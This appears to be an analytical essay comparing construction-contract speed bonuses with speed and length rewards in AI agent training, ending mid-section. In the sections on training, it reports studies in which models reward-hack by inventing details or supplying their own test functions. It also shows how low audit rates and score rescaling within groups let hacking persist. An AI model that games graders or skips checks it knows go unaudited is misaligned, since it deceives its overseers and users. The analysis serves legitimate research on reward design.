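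Clauses for timely completion are common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to more standardized work and to buyers who can specify and monitor quality. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel the deadline. Road agencies monitor quality as commercial buyers do when they measure density or smoothness, but they are closer to homeowners when nobody tests a weld.

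In the model, an owner who can separate the tasks does best by giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong bonuses and the rest to a second worker with weaker bonuses. An agency does something like this when it pays a contractor for speed but keeps inspectors on fixed pay and outside the construction team. Caltrans ended that separation for the weld inspectors on the Bay Bridge.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They treat a trained model as dividing a fixed budget of effort among many qualities, only some of which the grader scores. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the grader, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the trained model's behavior. An ungraded quality then gets only $1-\lambda$ of the weight the designer would give it, or a fifth if $\lambda$ is 0.8. They prove that, under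 these assumptions, ungraded qualities get too little effort. They expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and ten tools make 45 pairs.

The proof depends on the budget being fixed, so that using more of it on one quality leaves less for the others. A length penalty creates a direct tradeoff between speed and checking, since every check uses tokens. The exception is a check that catches a mistake early and saves a longer repair.

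### The condition for skipping a check

For a single check, the choice comes down to a comparison. Let $b$ be the bonus gained by skipping it, $p$ the detection probability, and $L$ the loss if caught. Skipping pays when

$$b > pL.$$

Suppose a contractor can save two days by skipping tests on a set of welds, and the bonus is $30,000 a day. Skipping the tests earns $60,000. If there is a 2% chance that a bad weld will leave the contractor with a $2 million repair bill, the expected loss is $40,000, so skipping gains $20,000 on average. The gain falls to zero when the chance is 3%. At 10%, the expected loss is $200,000, far more than the bonus.

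The detection probability can be as low as 2% even when the welds aren't unusually good. Suppose one in five untested sets contains a serious flaw, a quarter of those flaws are discovered, and the contractor pays for 40% of the discovered flaws. Multiplying the three gives 2%. The share the contractor pays for can be low even for a famous defect, as the dropped penalty for the Bay Bridge rods suggests.

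The public is more likely than the contractor to bear the cost of a flaw, because a flaw can do harm even if nobody traces it to the contractor. Suppose every serious flaw eventually costs somebody $2 million. Skipping the tests then costs the public an expected $400,000 and saves two days worth $60,000 to drivers, but the contractor still comes out ahead.

The condition assumes that the contractor cares only about average gains and losses. A cautious firm may refuse even a 2% chance of a $2 million bill. A firm with only $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $10,000 and it has more reason to skip the tests.

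### The same condition in training

Suppose an agent's rollout scores 1 if it passes the grader and 0 if it fails, and loses 0.06 to a length penalty if it runs a final check. If rollouts with the check always pass, they score 0.94. If the grader catches a failure in 3% of rollouts without the check, those rollouts average 0.97, and training favors skipping it. If the grader catches a failure in 20% of them, they average 0.80, and training favors the check.

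These odds affect training even if the agent doesn't know them. At the 3% rate, the grader has a 78% chance of catching no failures in a group with eight unchecked rollouts. In most groups, then, the only pattern in the scores is that shorter rollouts did better. Some training methods also rescale scores within each group, which can enlarge a small bonus.

A success-gated speed reward goes only to rollouts that the grader accepts as correct, but some of those may have flaws the grader misses. In the 3% case, 97 out of 100 unchecked rollouts pass and earn the full speed reward, whether or not they have such flaws.

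Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* how this kind of error can grow in a simple simulated training task. The reward rose steadily as the grader accepted more answers, but hacks made up a growing share of the accepted answers, and the number of correct answers eventually fell.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that flaws a grader can't detect don't all grow at the same rate during training. They trained small language models against two learned graders that couldn't verify facts. One grader gave higher scores to confident details. The two models trained against it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% and 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. But the models' tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer hardly changed, because the graders didn't penalize it or give it extra reward.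 A speed bonus does give extra reward for skipping a check, so skipping is more like inventing details.

### Can a heavy penalty make up for rare detection?

By the condition above, a 2% chance of losing $2 million should deter as well as a 20% chance of losing $200,000. Wang and colleagues tested the same idea while training a model. They used more reliable graders to audit a random fraction of the model's answers and penalized those that the usual grader had overrated. When they audited less often, they raised the penalties in proportion.

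Other language models then compared the trained model's answers with those from before this training. When audits covered 20% of its answers, the trained model won 71.4% of the comparisons. When audits covered 2% and fines were ten times as heavy, it won 67.2%, barely more than the 66.6% it won without audits. Wang and colleagues think the rarer audits helped less partly because a few heavily fined answers dominate an update, which makes training erratic.

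Heavy penalties also had limited effect in the experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model solved programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own test function, which it did in about a quarter of attempts at the start. The researchers audited some of the passing attempts with a full set of real tests, beginning with problems that few attempts had passed. Hacking fell below 0.3% in both runs when they audited 20% of passing attempts, but rose to 40% and 45% in the two runs where they audited 10%.

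At the 10% audit rate, a penalty more than four times as large cut hacking to about 2%, but hacking climbed back to 45% when training continued. One likely reason is that rescaling the scores in each group limits how strongly training can push against any single attempt. In a group of 16, an attempt's rescaled score cannot fall below -3.75, however large the penalty. A developer therefore can't keep raising $L$ in the condition to make up for a low $p$.

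Neither set of audits involved an agent choosing whether to run a check while being rewarded for speed, so the audits provide evidence about detection but don't test the whole condition.

### Removing waste and removing care

Skipping a check is sometimes worthwhile. If only one in 100 untested sets of welds had a serious flaw, the tests would prevent $20,000 of expected damage but cost drivers $60,000 in delay. Dropping them would remove waste, meaning time that costs more than it adds to the quality of the work. If one in five had a serious flaw, the tests would prevent $400,000 of expected damage, so dropping them would remove care. The contractor would earn the same $60,000 bonus for dropping the tests in either case.

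Much of the time in a construction schedule is unrelated to how carefully the crew works. Bajari and Lewis describe how contractors plan a job around its critical path, the sequence of activities that determines the finishing date, and usually add about 5% for contingencies. Activities off that path already have some slack. A contractor can save days by cutting the contingency time or arranging for materials to arrive when the crew needs them. Better planning may even improve quality, for example by ensuring that the inspector is on site before the concrete arrives. In that case, $C_{12}$ in the multitask model would be negative.

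Some firms are also better at working fast. Bajari and Lewis estimate that the cost of acceleration varies more among contractors bidding for the same job than from job to job. Large firms and firms close to the site offered to finish sooner, which suggests greater capacity. But a firm could also have low acceleration costs because it skips checks, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from bidding data.

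A length penalty has the same limitation. It rewards an agent equally for saving 500 tokens by not rereading a file or by not testing its program on an empty input. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues added a length penalty that kept answers close to their original length. The trained model's win rate fell from 66.6% to 60.4%, so some of the text the penalty removed was probably useful.

### Reputation and professional norms

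If being caught would cost a contractor with a good reputation $1.5 million in future profits on top of the repair bill, $L$ rises to $3.5 million. At a 2% detection probability, the expected loss is then $70,000, and the contractor does better to test the welds. But reputation gives weak protection against defects that stay hidden, because it suffers only if somebody discovers the defect and connects it to the contractor. Reputation also matters less when an agency has to hire the lowest bidder.

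Professional norms don't depend on discovery in the same way. A technician may refuse to sign for a test that nobody ran, even if there is no chance of being caught. If skipping has a personal cost of $k$ to the people doing it, it pays only when

$$b > pL + k.$$

In the weld example, skipping the tests is not worthwhile if $k$ is more than $20,000. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for people who do some work without extra pay, so a fixed wage can produce careful work in their model.

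An agent in training usually has no reputation to protect, because the grader scores each rollout without considering earlier ones. Earlier training may have given the agent a habit of checking its work, which functions a little like a norm. But if rollouts without the check keep scoring higher, training will tend to gradually remove the habit.

### What happened when employers paid for output

The clearest field evidence for the model comes from *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015). The researchers offered workers at five electronics and clock factories in China output bonuses worth about 40% of base pay. Managers inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace a defect to the worker responsible, so the detection probability for an individual worker was close to zero. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who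 had made it.

Across 126 workers, output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%, which would turn a rate of 1 in 100 into about 1.7 in 100. The effect depended on how the workers were already paid. Among those on a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among those already on piece rates, who earned a set amount per unit, output rose by only 3.7% and the defect rate didn't rise significantly. In the published paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again found a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages.

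Highway contractors who bid a fixed price already have a reason to work quickly and cheaply, so a time bonus may affect them less than the factory bonus affected workers on flat wages. The fixed price may also have made contractors somewhat less careful before any bonus was offered.

Hong and colleagues point out in their 2015 review that other studies give mixed results. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality from an output bonus, but managers could see the quality of the work on those tasks. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India raised students' results on the rewarded measures without harming their results on others. In another experiment, workers on piece rates did better work than workers on flat wages.

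One study in the review looked directly at paying for speed. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit reports before a deadline, the reports arrived much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse. Their reports to the authors became slightly shorter. That doesn't necessarily make the reports worse, but the change appeared in the part of the work that referees did anonymously.

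Hong and colleagues suspect that many studies find little harm because employers could see the quality they weren't paying for, or made workers pay for defects. For example, windshield installers on piece rates had to redo faulty installations at their own expense.

Highway studies mostly measure quality that the agency can see. Neither the California deductions nor the more fragile Michigan results showed a significant loss of quality. Bajari and Lewis also cite a comparison by Fick and colleagues, in which 22 contracts with time incentives had about the same quality deductions and adjustments as 455 standard ones. These findings are evidence against widespread visible harm, but the model predicts harm mainly in work that nobody inspects. Testing that prediction on roads would require something like the secret inspections in the Chinese factories. An agency could open up finished work on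 a random sample of jobs, with and without bonuses, and not tell contractors beforehand where it would look.

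## Contract terms that protect quality

In the weld example, skipping the tests earns the contractor $60,000 but carries an expected loss of $40,000. A highway agency can make skipping them unprofitable by reducing the reward for speed, finding more defects, or making each defect cost the contractor more.

### Choosing which jobs get a bonus

FHWA's 1989 advisory recommends against using time bonuses routinely. Suitable jobs include major repairs on busy urban roads, bridges that are out of service, and work that forces drivers onto long detours. The contractor should be able to finish the accelerated part in one construction season. FHWA also wants complete and accurate plans, and it advises against a bonus before the state has secured all the land. If an error in the drawings delays a crew by a week, the crew has to make up the time, and cutting testing or curing may be the easiest way.

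Agencies seem to choose which projects get a speed bonus mainly by traffic. In the National Academies survey, they rated road user cost about 60% more important than special events, political pressure or expected feedback. None of these factors concerns how well the agency can inspect the work, although the multitask model predicts that a bonus does the most harm where the agency can't measure the contractor's care. Resurfacing is a good candidate because the agency can take cores anywhere along the finished road. A major bridge that is out of service also qualifies under FHWA's criteria, but much of its quality depends on welds and buried steel, which are harder to inspect.

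Fick and colleagues wrote a guide to help agencies decide when to use a time incentive, which type to choose and how much to pay. They recommend identifying jobs that suit an incentive early, so that engineers can design them for fast construction. Michigan said it usually decided late in design.

### Realistic target dates

An easy target wastes money, but a very demanding one leaves the crew no time to recover from bad luck. FHWA warns that a contractor who thinks a date is impossible won't try to meet it. It still advises granting an extension only if the contractor shows why more workers, overtime or round-the-clock shifts can't recover the lost time, and it says both sides should expect to fit extra work into the original schedule. Almost a third of the agencies in the National Academies survey allowed no extensions for any reason.

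Under North Dakota's milder rule, the bonus date never moves, but the state can postpone the date when late charges begin. A contractor delayed for an accepted reason may lose the bonus but doesn't also face a charge that grows every day, so it has less reason to rush when the job is already behind schedule.

### Caps and lower daily rates

FHWA's advisory recommends capping a time bonus at 5% of the contract amount. That was the average bonus on the experimental projects that preceded the 1984 policy change, so it reflects what states had paid rather than any evidence about quality. FHWA recommends the cap to limit the cost to the state if engineers set too late a target date, and says experienced states may not need one.

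On a $10 million contract, the cap is $500,000, which a contractor earning $30,000 for each day it finishes early reaches after 17 days. A contractor on course to finish 25 days early gains nothing by skipping two days of weld tests, but one on course to finish ten days early gains $60,000. The cap therefore protects quality least when the target is demanding. FHWA also recommends leaving late charges uncapped. On this contract, a contractor running 40 days late would owe $1.2 million and would still save $30,000 for each day it recovered.

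In *Setting Maximum Incentive for Incentive/Disincentive Contracts for Highway Projects*, Shr and Chen (2004) object to fixed caps on bonuses because a high cap can waste public money and a low one can weaken the incentive. They used Florida projects to estimate how construction cost varies with duration, then used that estimate and the bonus rate to find the best maximum bonus for each job. Their model weighs cost against time but does not include quality.

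Texas limits the daily rate as well as the number of bonus days. According to TxDOT's *Calculating Road User Costs and Value of Delay Time*, the rate should be 25% of the road user cost. If the road user cost in the weld example is $30,000 a day, the Texas rate is $7,500, and skipping the tests earns $15,000, which is less than the expected loss of $40,000.

A lower rate makes every shortcut less profitable, including those that nobody discovers. It also weakens the incentive to work faster honestly, but perhaps not by much. In Bajari and Lewis's simulation, contractors still achieved two-thirds of the time saving when the rate was a tenth of the drivers' loss.

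### Paying for measured quality

Many agencies adjust the price of paving according to test results. They divide the work into lots, take random samples from each, and estimate the percentage of the material that falls within the specified limits. That percentage determines the pay factor, the share of the price that the contractor receives. A common formula is

$$PF = 55 + 0.5 \times PWL,$$

where $PF$ is the pay factor and $PWL$ is the percentage within limits. A contractor with 90% of its material within limits receives full pay, and one with 100% receives a 5% bonus.

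Suppose a lot of asphalt is worth $160,000 and its density must be at least 92%. A careful crew averages 93.2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If density follows a bell curve, 88.5% of the material meets the limit and the contractor receives about $158,800. A hurried crew makes fewer passes with the roller and averages 92.5%. Only 69.1% of the material then meets the limit, and the contractor receives about $143,300, which is $15,500 less. With a time bonus of $30,000 a day, hurrying pays only if it saves more than about half a day on that lot.

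*Use of Quality Price Adjustments in Federal-Aid Highway Construction* (Fouch, 2023) sets out FHWA's current guidance. The agency supports quality bonuses of up to about 5% of the unit price, provided they depend on easily measured physical properties that reflect better performance. It prefers equations to stepped tables because it considers equations less open to fraud. Under Kentucky's stepped scale, for example, a density of 93.9% earned full pay and 94% earned a bonus, so raising a reading by a tenth of a percentage point could earn a contractor the bonus. Under the equation above, such a small change in density would alter the payment only slightly.

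Fraud is a particular concern when the contractor's own tests affect its pay, and Fouch calls the state's verification of those tests "a continuing area of challenge".

A vehicle can measure smoothness along the whole road, so it is harder for a contractor to earn a smoothness bonus while neglecting unsampled spots. But a contractor can grind bumps off a finished surface without improving the layers underneath. If the state bases density payments only on cores from the middle of a lane, a hurried crew has little reason to roll the joints well. FHWA advises states to base payment on all the properties that contribute to a pavement's life, but this helps only with properties that someone can measure.

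There is little direct evidence on how contractors respond to these payments. Kentucky made them on projects with and without time bonuses, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the payments' effect. Baladi and Leveret's study of Michigan's quality bonuses was inconclusive.

The National Academies survey hints that tests miss some faults. Only five of 32 agencies had seen quality problems that they attributed to acceleration. But in interviews, most of the four contractor field staff thought time incentives slightly harmed quality, while other groups generally saw no effect. The researchers suggest that office staff judge a job by its specifications, while field staff know about its "hidden blemishes", minor imperfections in work that met the specifications. Some of Minnesota's field staff also believed that A+B and lane rental had reduced quality.

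An agency could strengthen these payments by multiplying the time bonus by the pay factor. A contractor with a pay factor of 90% would then lose $50,000 of a $500,000 time bonus as well as 10% of the asphalt price. This would make measured defects more expensive on the jobs where the contractor has most to gain from rushing, but it would not deter unmeasured ones.

### Retained payment and bonds

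Under retained payment, the agency holds back part of each bill, often 5% or 10%, until it accepts the work. If it finds a defect before then, it already has some of the money for repairs and doesn't have to sue for it. The contractor can still dispute the deduction, as American Bridge/Fluor did on the Bay Bridge.

Retained payment does little to protect against hidden defects, because the contractor usually receives the money before they appear. Holding the money for longer would help but could be expensive. On a $10 million contract with 5% retained, a contractor that borrowed $500,000 to replace the retained money for five years at 8% would pay about $235,000 in interest. Bidders would presumably add that cost to their prices.

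With a bond, a surety company promises to cover the cost if the contractor fails to meet its obligations, so the contractor's cash isn't tied up. Pennsylvania requires a five-year bond worth half the value of the pavement contract on its warranted roads (Pierce, 2020, *Where Are We Now with Performance-Based Pavement Warranties?*). A bond matters most when a firm has too few assets to pay for a serious defect. It also gives the surety a reason to turn away contractors with poor records.

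But sureties may also turn away sound contractors. In their survey for *State-of-Practice of Warranty Contracting in the United States*, Bayraktar, Cui and colleagues found surety companies unwilling to underwrite contractors. Pavement Interactive's *Performance Specifications* explains that warranties of two to seven years worry sureties because the contractor typically has no say in the pavement's design and no control over how much traffic later uses it.

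### Do warranties make roads last longer?

A warranty makes the contractor responsible for certain defects after acceptance. A materials and workmanship warranty covers only faults within the contractor's control. A performance warranty requires the road to stay within limits for problems such as cracks, ruts and roughness. Warranties on asphalt usually last three to five years, and those on concrete five to ten.

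The most encouraging results come from Indiana, which built ten interstate projects with five-year warranties between 1996 and 2007. *Running back guarantee?*, a Roads & Bridges article by the Purdue University researchers who evaluated the projects, compares five of them with similar roads built in the same years. The roads with warranties lasted 12 to 17 years and the others 10 to 14, and each road with a warranty lasted one to seven years longer than its counterpart. One of the roads was still in service. The researchers also found that the pavements of the ten warranted projects were, on average, about 24% smoother than those of 116 ordinary interstate projects.

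For most of these roads, the service lives are actual rather than projected, which makes them more reliable. The official summary of the research, *Performance of Warranted Asphalt Pavements* (Haddock and McDaniel, 2016), reports that warranted pavements could last 10 to 14 years longer than others. The actual difference in the five pairs was much smaller. Even the actual lives depend partly on state decisions, because the researchers counted a road's life as ending when Indiana awarded the next construction contract. A shortage of money could therefore make a road appear to last longer.

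Goldbaum (2012), however, concluded in *Cost-Benefit Evaluation of Short-Term Warranties for Hot Mix Asphalt Pavements* that Colorado's warranties were not cost-effective. The study compared ten warranted projects with ten similar projects without warranties. Eight of the warranties lasted three years and two lasted five. After three years, the warranted roads were smoother, but after ten they were rougher, with slightly deeper ruts and more cracks across the lane. Their initial cost was also $12,635 higher per lane-mile.

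The ten-year comparison may be biased against the warranties. The ordinary roads became smoother between year three and year ten, which roads don't do by themselves. Colorado had spent $5,616 more per lane-mile maintaining them than it spent on the warranted roads, so repairs may explain part of the difference. But the contractors who built the warranted roads said they would do little, if anything, differently. If the warranties didn't change how they worked, there is no reason to expect better roads.

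Other studies found more modest benefits from warranties. *Statistical Assessment of the Cost Effectiveness of Highway Pavement Warranty Contracts* used regression models to compare similar asphalt overlays on old concrete, and found that average service life was about 10% longer with a warranty. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation found that warranted asphalt on a flexible base was smoother and in better condition after 12 years. But agencies often reserve warranties for jobs with few complications. Pennsylvania, for instance, uses them where the base and drainage are good. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from using warranties on easier jobs.

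None of these comparisons tests whether a warranty prevents the harm from a speed bonus, but Alberta combines a long warranty with pressure to finish on time. Under some contracts, one company designs, builds, finances and operates a road for 30 years, and pays penalties if the road opens late. When the company returns the road, the pavement must need no more than a thin overlay for the next ten years. A company that saved a week by rolling the pavement badly would probably have to repair the damage itself.

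### What warranties cost and why states dropped them

Indiana's first warranted projects cost 1% to 25% more per ton of asphalt than their comparison roads. By 1998 and 1999, the difference had almost disappeared, and one warranted road was 4% cheaper. The researchers think contractors were cautious at first and then gained confidence. Bayraktar and colleagues put the national increase in initial costs at 0% to 15%.

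Warranties don't necessarily drive bidders away. In fiscal year 2000, the Ohio Department of Transportation required pavement warranties on 25 of its 38 new-pavement and major reconstruction projects, and the average number of bidders stayed the same. Even so, the state later limited their use. Ohio law had required warranties on at least a fifth of capital construction projects, and for at least seven years on new pavements. By 2005, according to FHWA, legislators had turned both minimums into maximums.

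Of the 50 American and Canadian agencies that Pierce surveyed, 19 used performance warranties, 14 had stopped and 17 had never used them. Of the 16 agencies that described their difficulties, half named assessing pavement condition and half named industry resistance. Indiana reportedly abandoned its program after trying to extend the warranties from five years to ten. After the Purdue results, it began looking at ways to revive the program.

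Disputes are usually about who caused the damage. A contractor can blame the state's design, a weak layer beneath its own work, or heavier traffic than the state predicted. Florida sends such disputes to a board with one member from each side and a third whom both sides accept, and the board's decision can't be appealed. In Michigan, officials first look at the road from a vehicle, then carry out a detailed inspection if the contractor disputes what they find.

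Colorado installed scales in the road to record passing trucks and check whether traffic had exceeded what the road was designed for. The weighing stations cost an average of $2,924 per lane-mile, more than the $2,624 that contractors charged for the warranties. A state without such records may find it hard to prove that a contractor should pay.

Most warranties also expire long before the road wears out, so a contractor needs to avoid only the defects that appear in the first few years. West Virginia addresses this with bonuses that grow over a nine-year warranty. For each of two measures, a condition rating and roughness, the contractor can earn 0.11% of the pavement price in the first year and 1.56% in the ninth, or $11,000 and $156,000 on a $10 million pavement. The penalty for failing to make required repairs is always twice the bonus. A contractor that builds a road to last nine years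 therefore earns much more than one whose road begins to fail after five.

A bad weld may stay hidden until after any of these warranties has expired, so the agency has to check this kind of work before the crew covers it.

### Independent inspection and hold points

Inspectors should not report to anyone responsible for the opening date. Caltrans violated this principle when it moved the Bay Bridge's weld inspectors under the construction team. Federal regulations address a related conflict by allowing an outside laboratory to do only one kind of testing on a project. The same laboratory can't, for example, run the contractor's quality tests and then verify them for the state. FHWA notes that this rule applies only to the National Highway System, and that states with shrinking budgets are hiring more consultants to check quality. A consultant who hopes to work for the contractor on another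 job has a reason to be lenient.

Accelerated work also requires more inspectors. In the National Academies survey, 70% of respondents said time incentives affected their staffing during construction. Agencies responded by using overtime, extra staff or consultants. The survey report cites recommendations that a project manager handle only one A+B job at a time and not be assigned to consecutive ones, and that each job have separate managers for the day and night shifts. If a state pays for speed but not for these people, it will probably inspect less of the work when the contractor has more reason to rush.

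A hold point is a stage that the crew may not pass until an inspector approves the work. For example, the crew may not pour concrete until someone has checked the reinforcing steel, or paint a joint until someone has reviewed its ultrasonic test. If the inspector enforces the hold point, the contractor can't earn two days of bonus by skipping the test.

Waiting for inspections and official decisions is the main cost of oversight. If a crew works ten hours a day and waits four hours for an inspector, it loses 40% of a day, worth $12,000 at the usual rate. FHWA recommends that states have someone with authority available whenever accelerated work is under way, and that contracts set time limits for official decisions, such as seven days to review shop drawings. If missing a limit stops the bonus clock, the state pays for its own delay and the work still gets inspected, whereas treating silence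 as approval can let untested work through when an inspector is busy.

Hold points would slow a job badly if they covered everything, so agencies rely on random samples for the rest. If a hurried crew has rolled 5% of a road poorly, 10 randomly placed cores have a 40% chance of including at least one from the bad part, and 50 cores have a 92% chance. The agency should choose the locations after the crew has finished, because a crew that knows them in advance may roll those spots with extra care.

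An agency can also look for skipped tests rather than defects. Suppose it audits one set of welds in ten and charges the contractor $250,000 if the crew never tested them. That adds $25,000 to the expected cost of skipping the test, even if every weld is perfect. The auditors have to retest some welds, since a contractor willing to skip a test might also invent its results.

### Past-performance scores

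An agency can grade each contractor when a job ends and use the grade in later bidding. It might limit how much work a poorly rated firm can take on, or add 2% to the firm's price when comparing bids. The agency would then treat a $10 million bid as $10.2 million, so the firm could lose the job to a rival that bid slightly more.

Losing one such contract at a 5% profit margin would cost the firm $500,000. With a 2% detection probability, that adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of skipping the weld tests, too little to change the decision. The score also has to reflect defects discovered after completion. If engineers grade a bridge on opening day and never revisit the grade, a contractor that skipped the tests may score well. If the engineers also give credit for finishing early, the grade adds to the reward for rushing.

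### Ranking the remedies

We can use the weld example to compare the remedies on the same scale. For the warranty, suppose the contractor always pays for flaws that appear within five years and pays for 40% of those found later. The results depend heavily on how many of the discovered flaws appear within the five years.

| Contract term | Gain from skipping the tests | Expected loss | Does skipping pay? |
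|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | $60,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Daily rate cut to a quarter | $15,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Bonus cap the contractor will easily reach | $0 | $40,000 | No |
| Random audits for missing tests | $60,000 | $65,000 | No |
| Warranty, half of discovered flaws appear in time | $60,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Warranty, a tenth of discovered flaws appear in time | $60,000 | $46,000 | Yes |
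| Past-performance score | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Retained payment until acceptance | $60,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

Reducing the gain from rushing should come first, because it works even if nobody finds a defect. The best way is to cut the daily rate. A cap is less dependable because it doesn't affect a contractor that doesn't expect to reach it. Choosing jobs carefully and setting realistic dates also help, and they cost little.

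Better detection of defects comes next, and it is at least as important as a lower rate for critical work that the crew will cover up. Hold points are the strongest remedy for such work, provided the inspectors aren't responsible for the schedule. Random audits can cover work that is too extensive to stop for. Pay factors also belong in this group because they immediately adjust payment for small differences in measured quality, but they protect only the properties that the agency samples.

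Terms that increase what a contractor loses when a defect is found rank last among the remedies for hidden defects, because a penalty deters less when detection is unlikely. Warranties are the best of these terms, and they rank higher for pavements, where damage tends to show within a few years. Past-performance scores and retained payment can reinforce good inspection but can't replace it. This ranking rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, since the warranty studies measured visible wear and no study has compared these remedies on defects that stay hidden.

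## How speed and token use are rewarded in agent training

A speed reward ties an agent's reward to the number of tokens, steps or minutes it uses, much as a highway contract sets a price on each day. Several developers and researchers have published their formulas, which differ in what they count as effort and in whether a failed attempt can earn a higher reward by being quick.

### A penalty that rises more slowly on long tasks

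The length penalty that Cursor used to train its Composer 2 coding model is

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}.$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens the model writes, the tokens its tools send back, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. If $q$ is zero, the penalty is a straight line and every extra unit of effort costs the same. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the formula becomes

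$$C(x)=2\left(\sqrt{1+x}-1\right).$$

Suppose for simplicity that $x$ counts steps. The first step then adds 0.83 to the penalty, the eleventh adds 0.30 and the 101st adds 0.10. The total penalty for a 100-step task is about four times that for a 10-step task, although the longer task takes ten times as many steps. A developer would scale these figures to suit the rest of the reward.

The curve therefore penalizes a final check less on a long task. One extra step adds about three times as much penalty after 10 steps as after 100. That helps quality if long tasks have more places for mistakes, but length is a poor guide to risk. A one-line change to a program that handles payments may deserve several checks, and this formula penalizes them heavily.

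The weights inside $x$ also matter, because an agent can move text from one category to another. For example, Cursor noticed during training that the model had started to leave long reasoning in code comments.

### A bonus for finishing sooner

The AI developer MiniMax rewards elapsed time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), its technical report on a family of models for agent work, gives the reward at each step as

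$$r_t=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{process}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{speed}}+r_t^{\text{perf}},$$

where

$$r_t^{\text{speed}}=h\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right).$$

The process term covers the agent's conduct during the task, with penalties for mixing languages or writing tool calls in the wrong format. The performance term covers how well the agent did the task. In the speed term, $T_{\text{completion}}$ is the time the rollout took, $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference time, and $h$ is a function that falls as $T_{\text{completion}}/T_{\text{baseline}}$ rises. MiniMax does not specify $h$.

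Suppose the reference time is 20 minutes, $\beta$ is 0.2, and $h$ falls linearly from 1 for an instant finish to 0 at 40 minutes. This example omits the process term and sets the performance term to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A correct rollout earns 1.10 if it takes 20 minutes and 1.15 if it takes 10. A rollout that fails after 30 minutes earns 0.05, and one that gives up after 2 minutes earns 0.19.

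Under the published formula, a failed rollout can still earn the speed reward. The version in *Forge*, MiniMax's post about its training system, also adds the speed and performance rewards together. MiniMax may apply an unpublished condition, since it says the purpose is to produce solutions that are "both correct and efficient". But under the formula as written, if every attempt at a hard task fails, the agent that gave up soonest gets the highest score.

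Cursor doesn't mention a condition of this kind either. If its penalty applies to failed rollouts too, quick failures lose less than slow ones.

### A free allowance for successful attempts

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe a small coding agent that they trained at Microsoft Research. Its speed reward is success-gated. If a correct rollout finishes normally after the agent has written $n$ tokens, its reward is

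$$R=\begin{cases}1, & n\le N\\[2pt] 1-\alpha\ln(n/N), & n>N.\end{cases}$$

The first $N$ tokens carry no penalty. The count includes the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls, but not the text that tools return. A failed rollout gets zero reward, regardless of its length.

With a free allowance of 8,000 tokens and $\alpha$ at 0.1, a correct rollout earns 1 if it uses 8,000 tokens or fewer, 0.93 if it uses 16,000, and 0.86 if it uses 32,000. Each doubling lowers the reward by about 0.07, so an extra 1,000 tokens matters much less on a long task than on a short one. Cursor's curve approaches the same logarithmic shape as $q$ gets close to 1.

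FrogNano's reward also contains a much larger speed incentive. If the agent solves the task but runs into a limit on time, turns or tokens, it receives 0.5. In the example above, using 32,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.14, while hitting a limit lowers it by 0.50. An agent close to its last turn therefore has a strong reason to stop checking its work and submit. Kim and colleagues limited the agent to 75 turns for the first four of its five rounds of training, then raised the limit to 150 for the last.

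### Multiplying correctness by a length factor

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, worked with models that solve mathematics problems rather than agents that use tools. Their reward is

$$R=\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)\right).$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $L$ is the length of the response, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same problem. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when its input is zero.

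If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. Even an extremely long correct response earns at least 0.80, while any wrong response earns nothing.

Because the formula compares each response with others to the same problem, it doesn't penalize the model for writing a long solution when a hard problem needs one. But as the model's responses get shorter during training, the average falls too, and a response of the new average length still earns 0.90, so the model always has an incentive to be shorter than average. By contrast, under FrogNano's fixed allowance, an agent that already uses fewer than $N$ tokens gains nothing by cutting more.

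Arora and Zanette prove that maximizing this reward preserves accuracy in an idealized setting. They assume that the model could learn any pattern of responses and that at least one possible response to each problem is correct. The proof also depends on the grader recognizing correct answers. A grader can do this for a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer, but an incomplete set of tests may accept an incorrect bug fix.

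### What success gating changes

The usual early-finish bonus for roadwork is success-gated in a limited sense, because the clock stops only when the contractor opens the road to traffic. A contractor that abandons the job halfway earns no bonus, whereas a speed reward that is not gated on success rewards an agent for abandoning a task early.

Limiting the speed bonus to successful rollouts matters most on hard tasks. Suppose testing and revising a solution raises an agent's chance of success from 10% to 15%, and skipping this work earns a bonus of 0.06. If failed rollouts can also earn the bonus, skipping scores 0.16 on average and doing the work scores 0.15, so training favors skipping. If only successes can earn it, skipping scores 10% of 1.06, or about 0.11, so training favors doing the work.

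The gate matters less on an easier task, because most attempts succeed and receive the bonus under either rule. If the same work raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, doing it scores 0.85 on average. Skipping it scores 0.86 without the gate and 0.848 with it.

### How group scoring magnifies a small penalty

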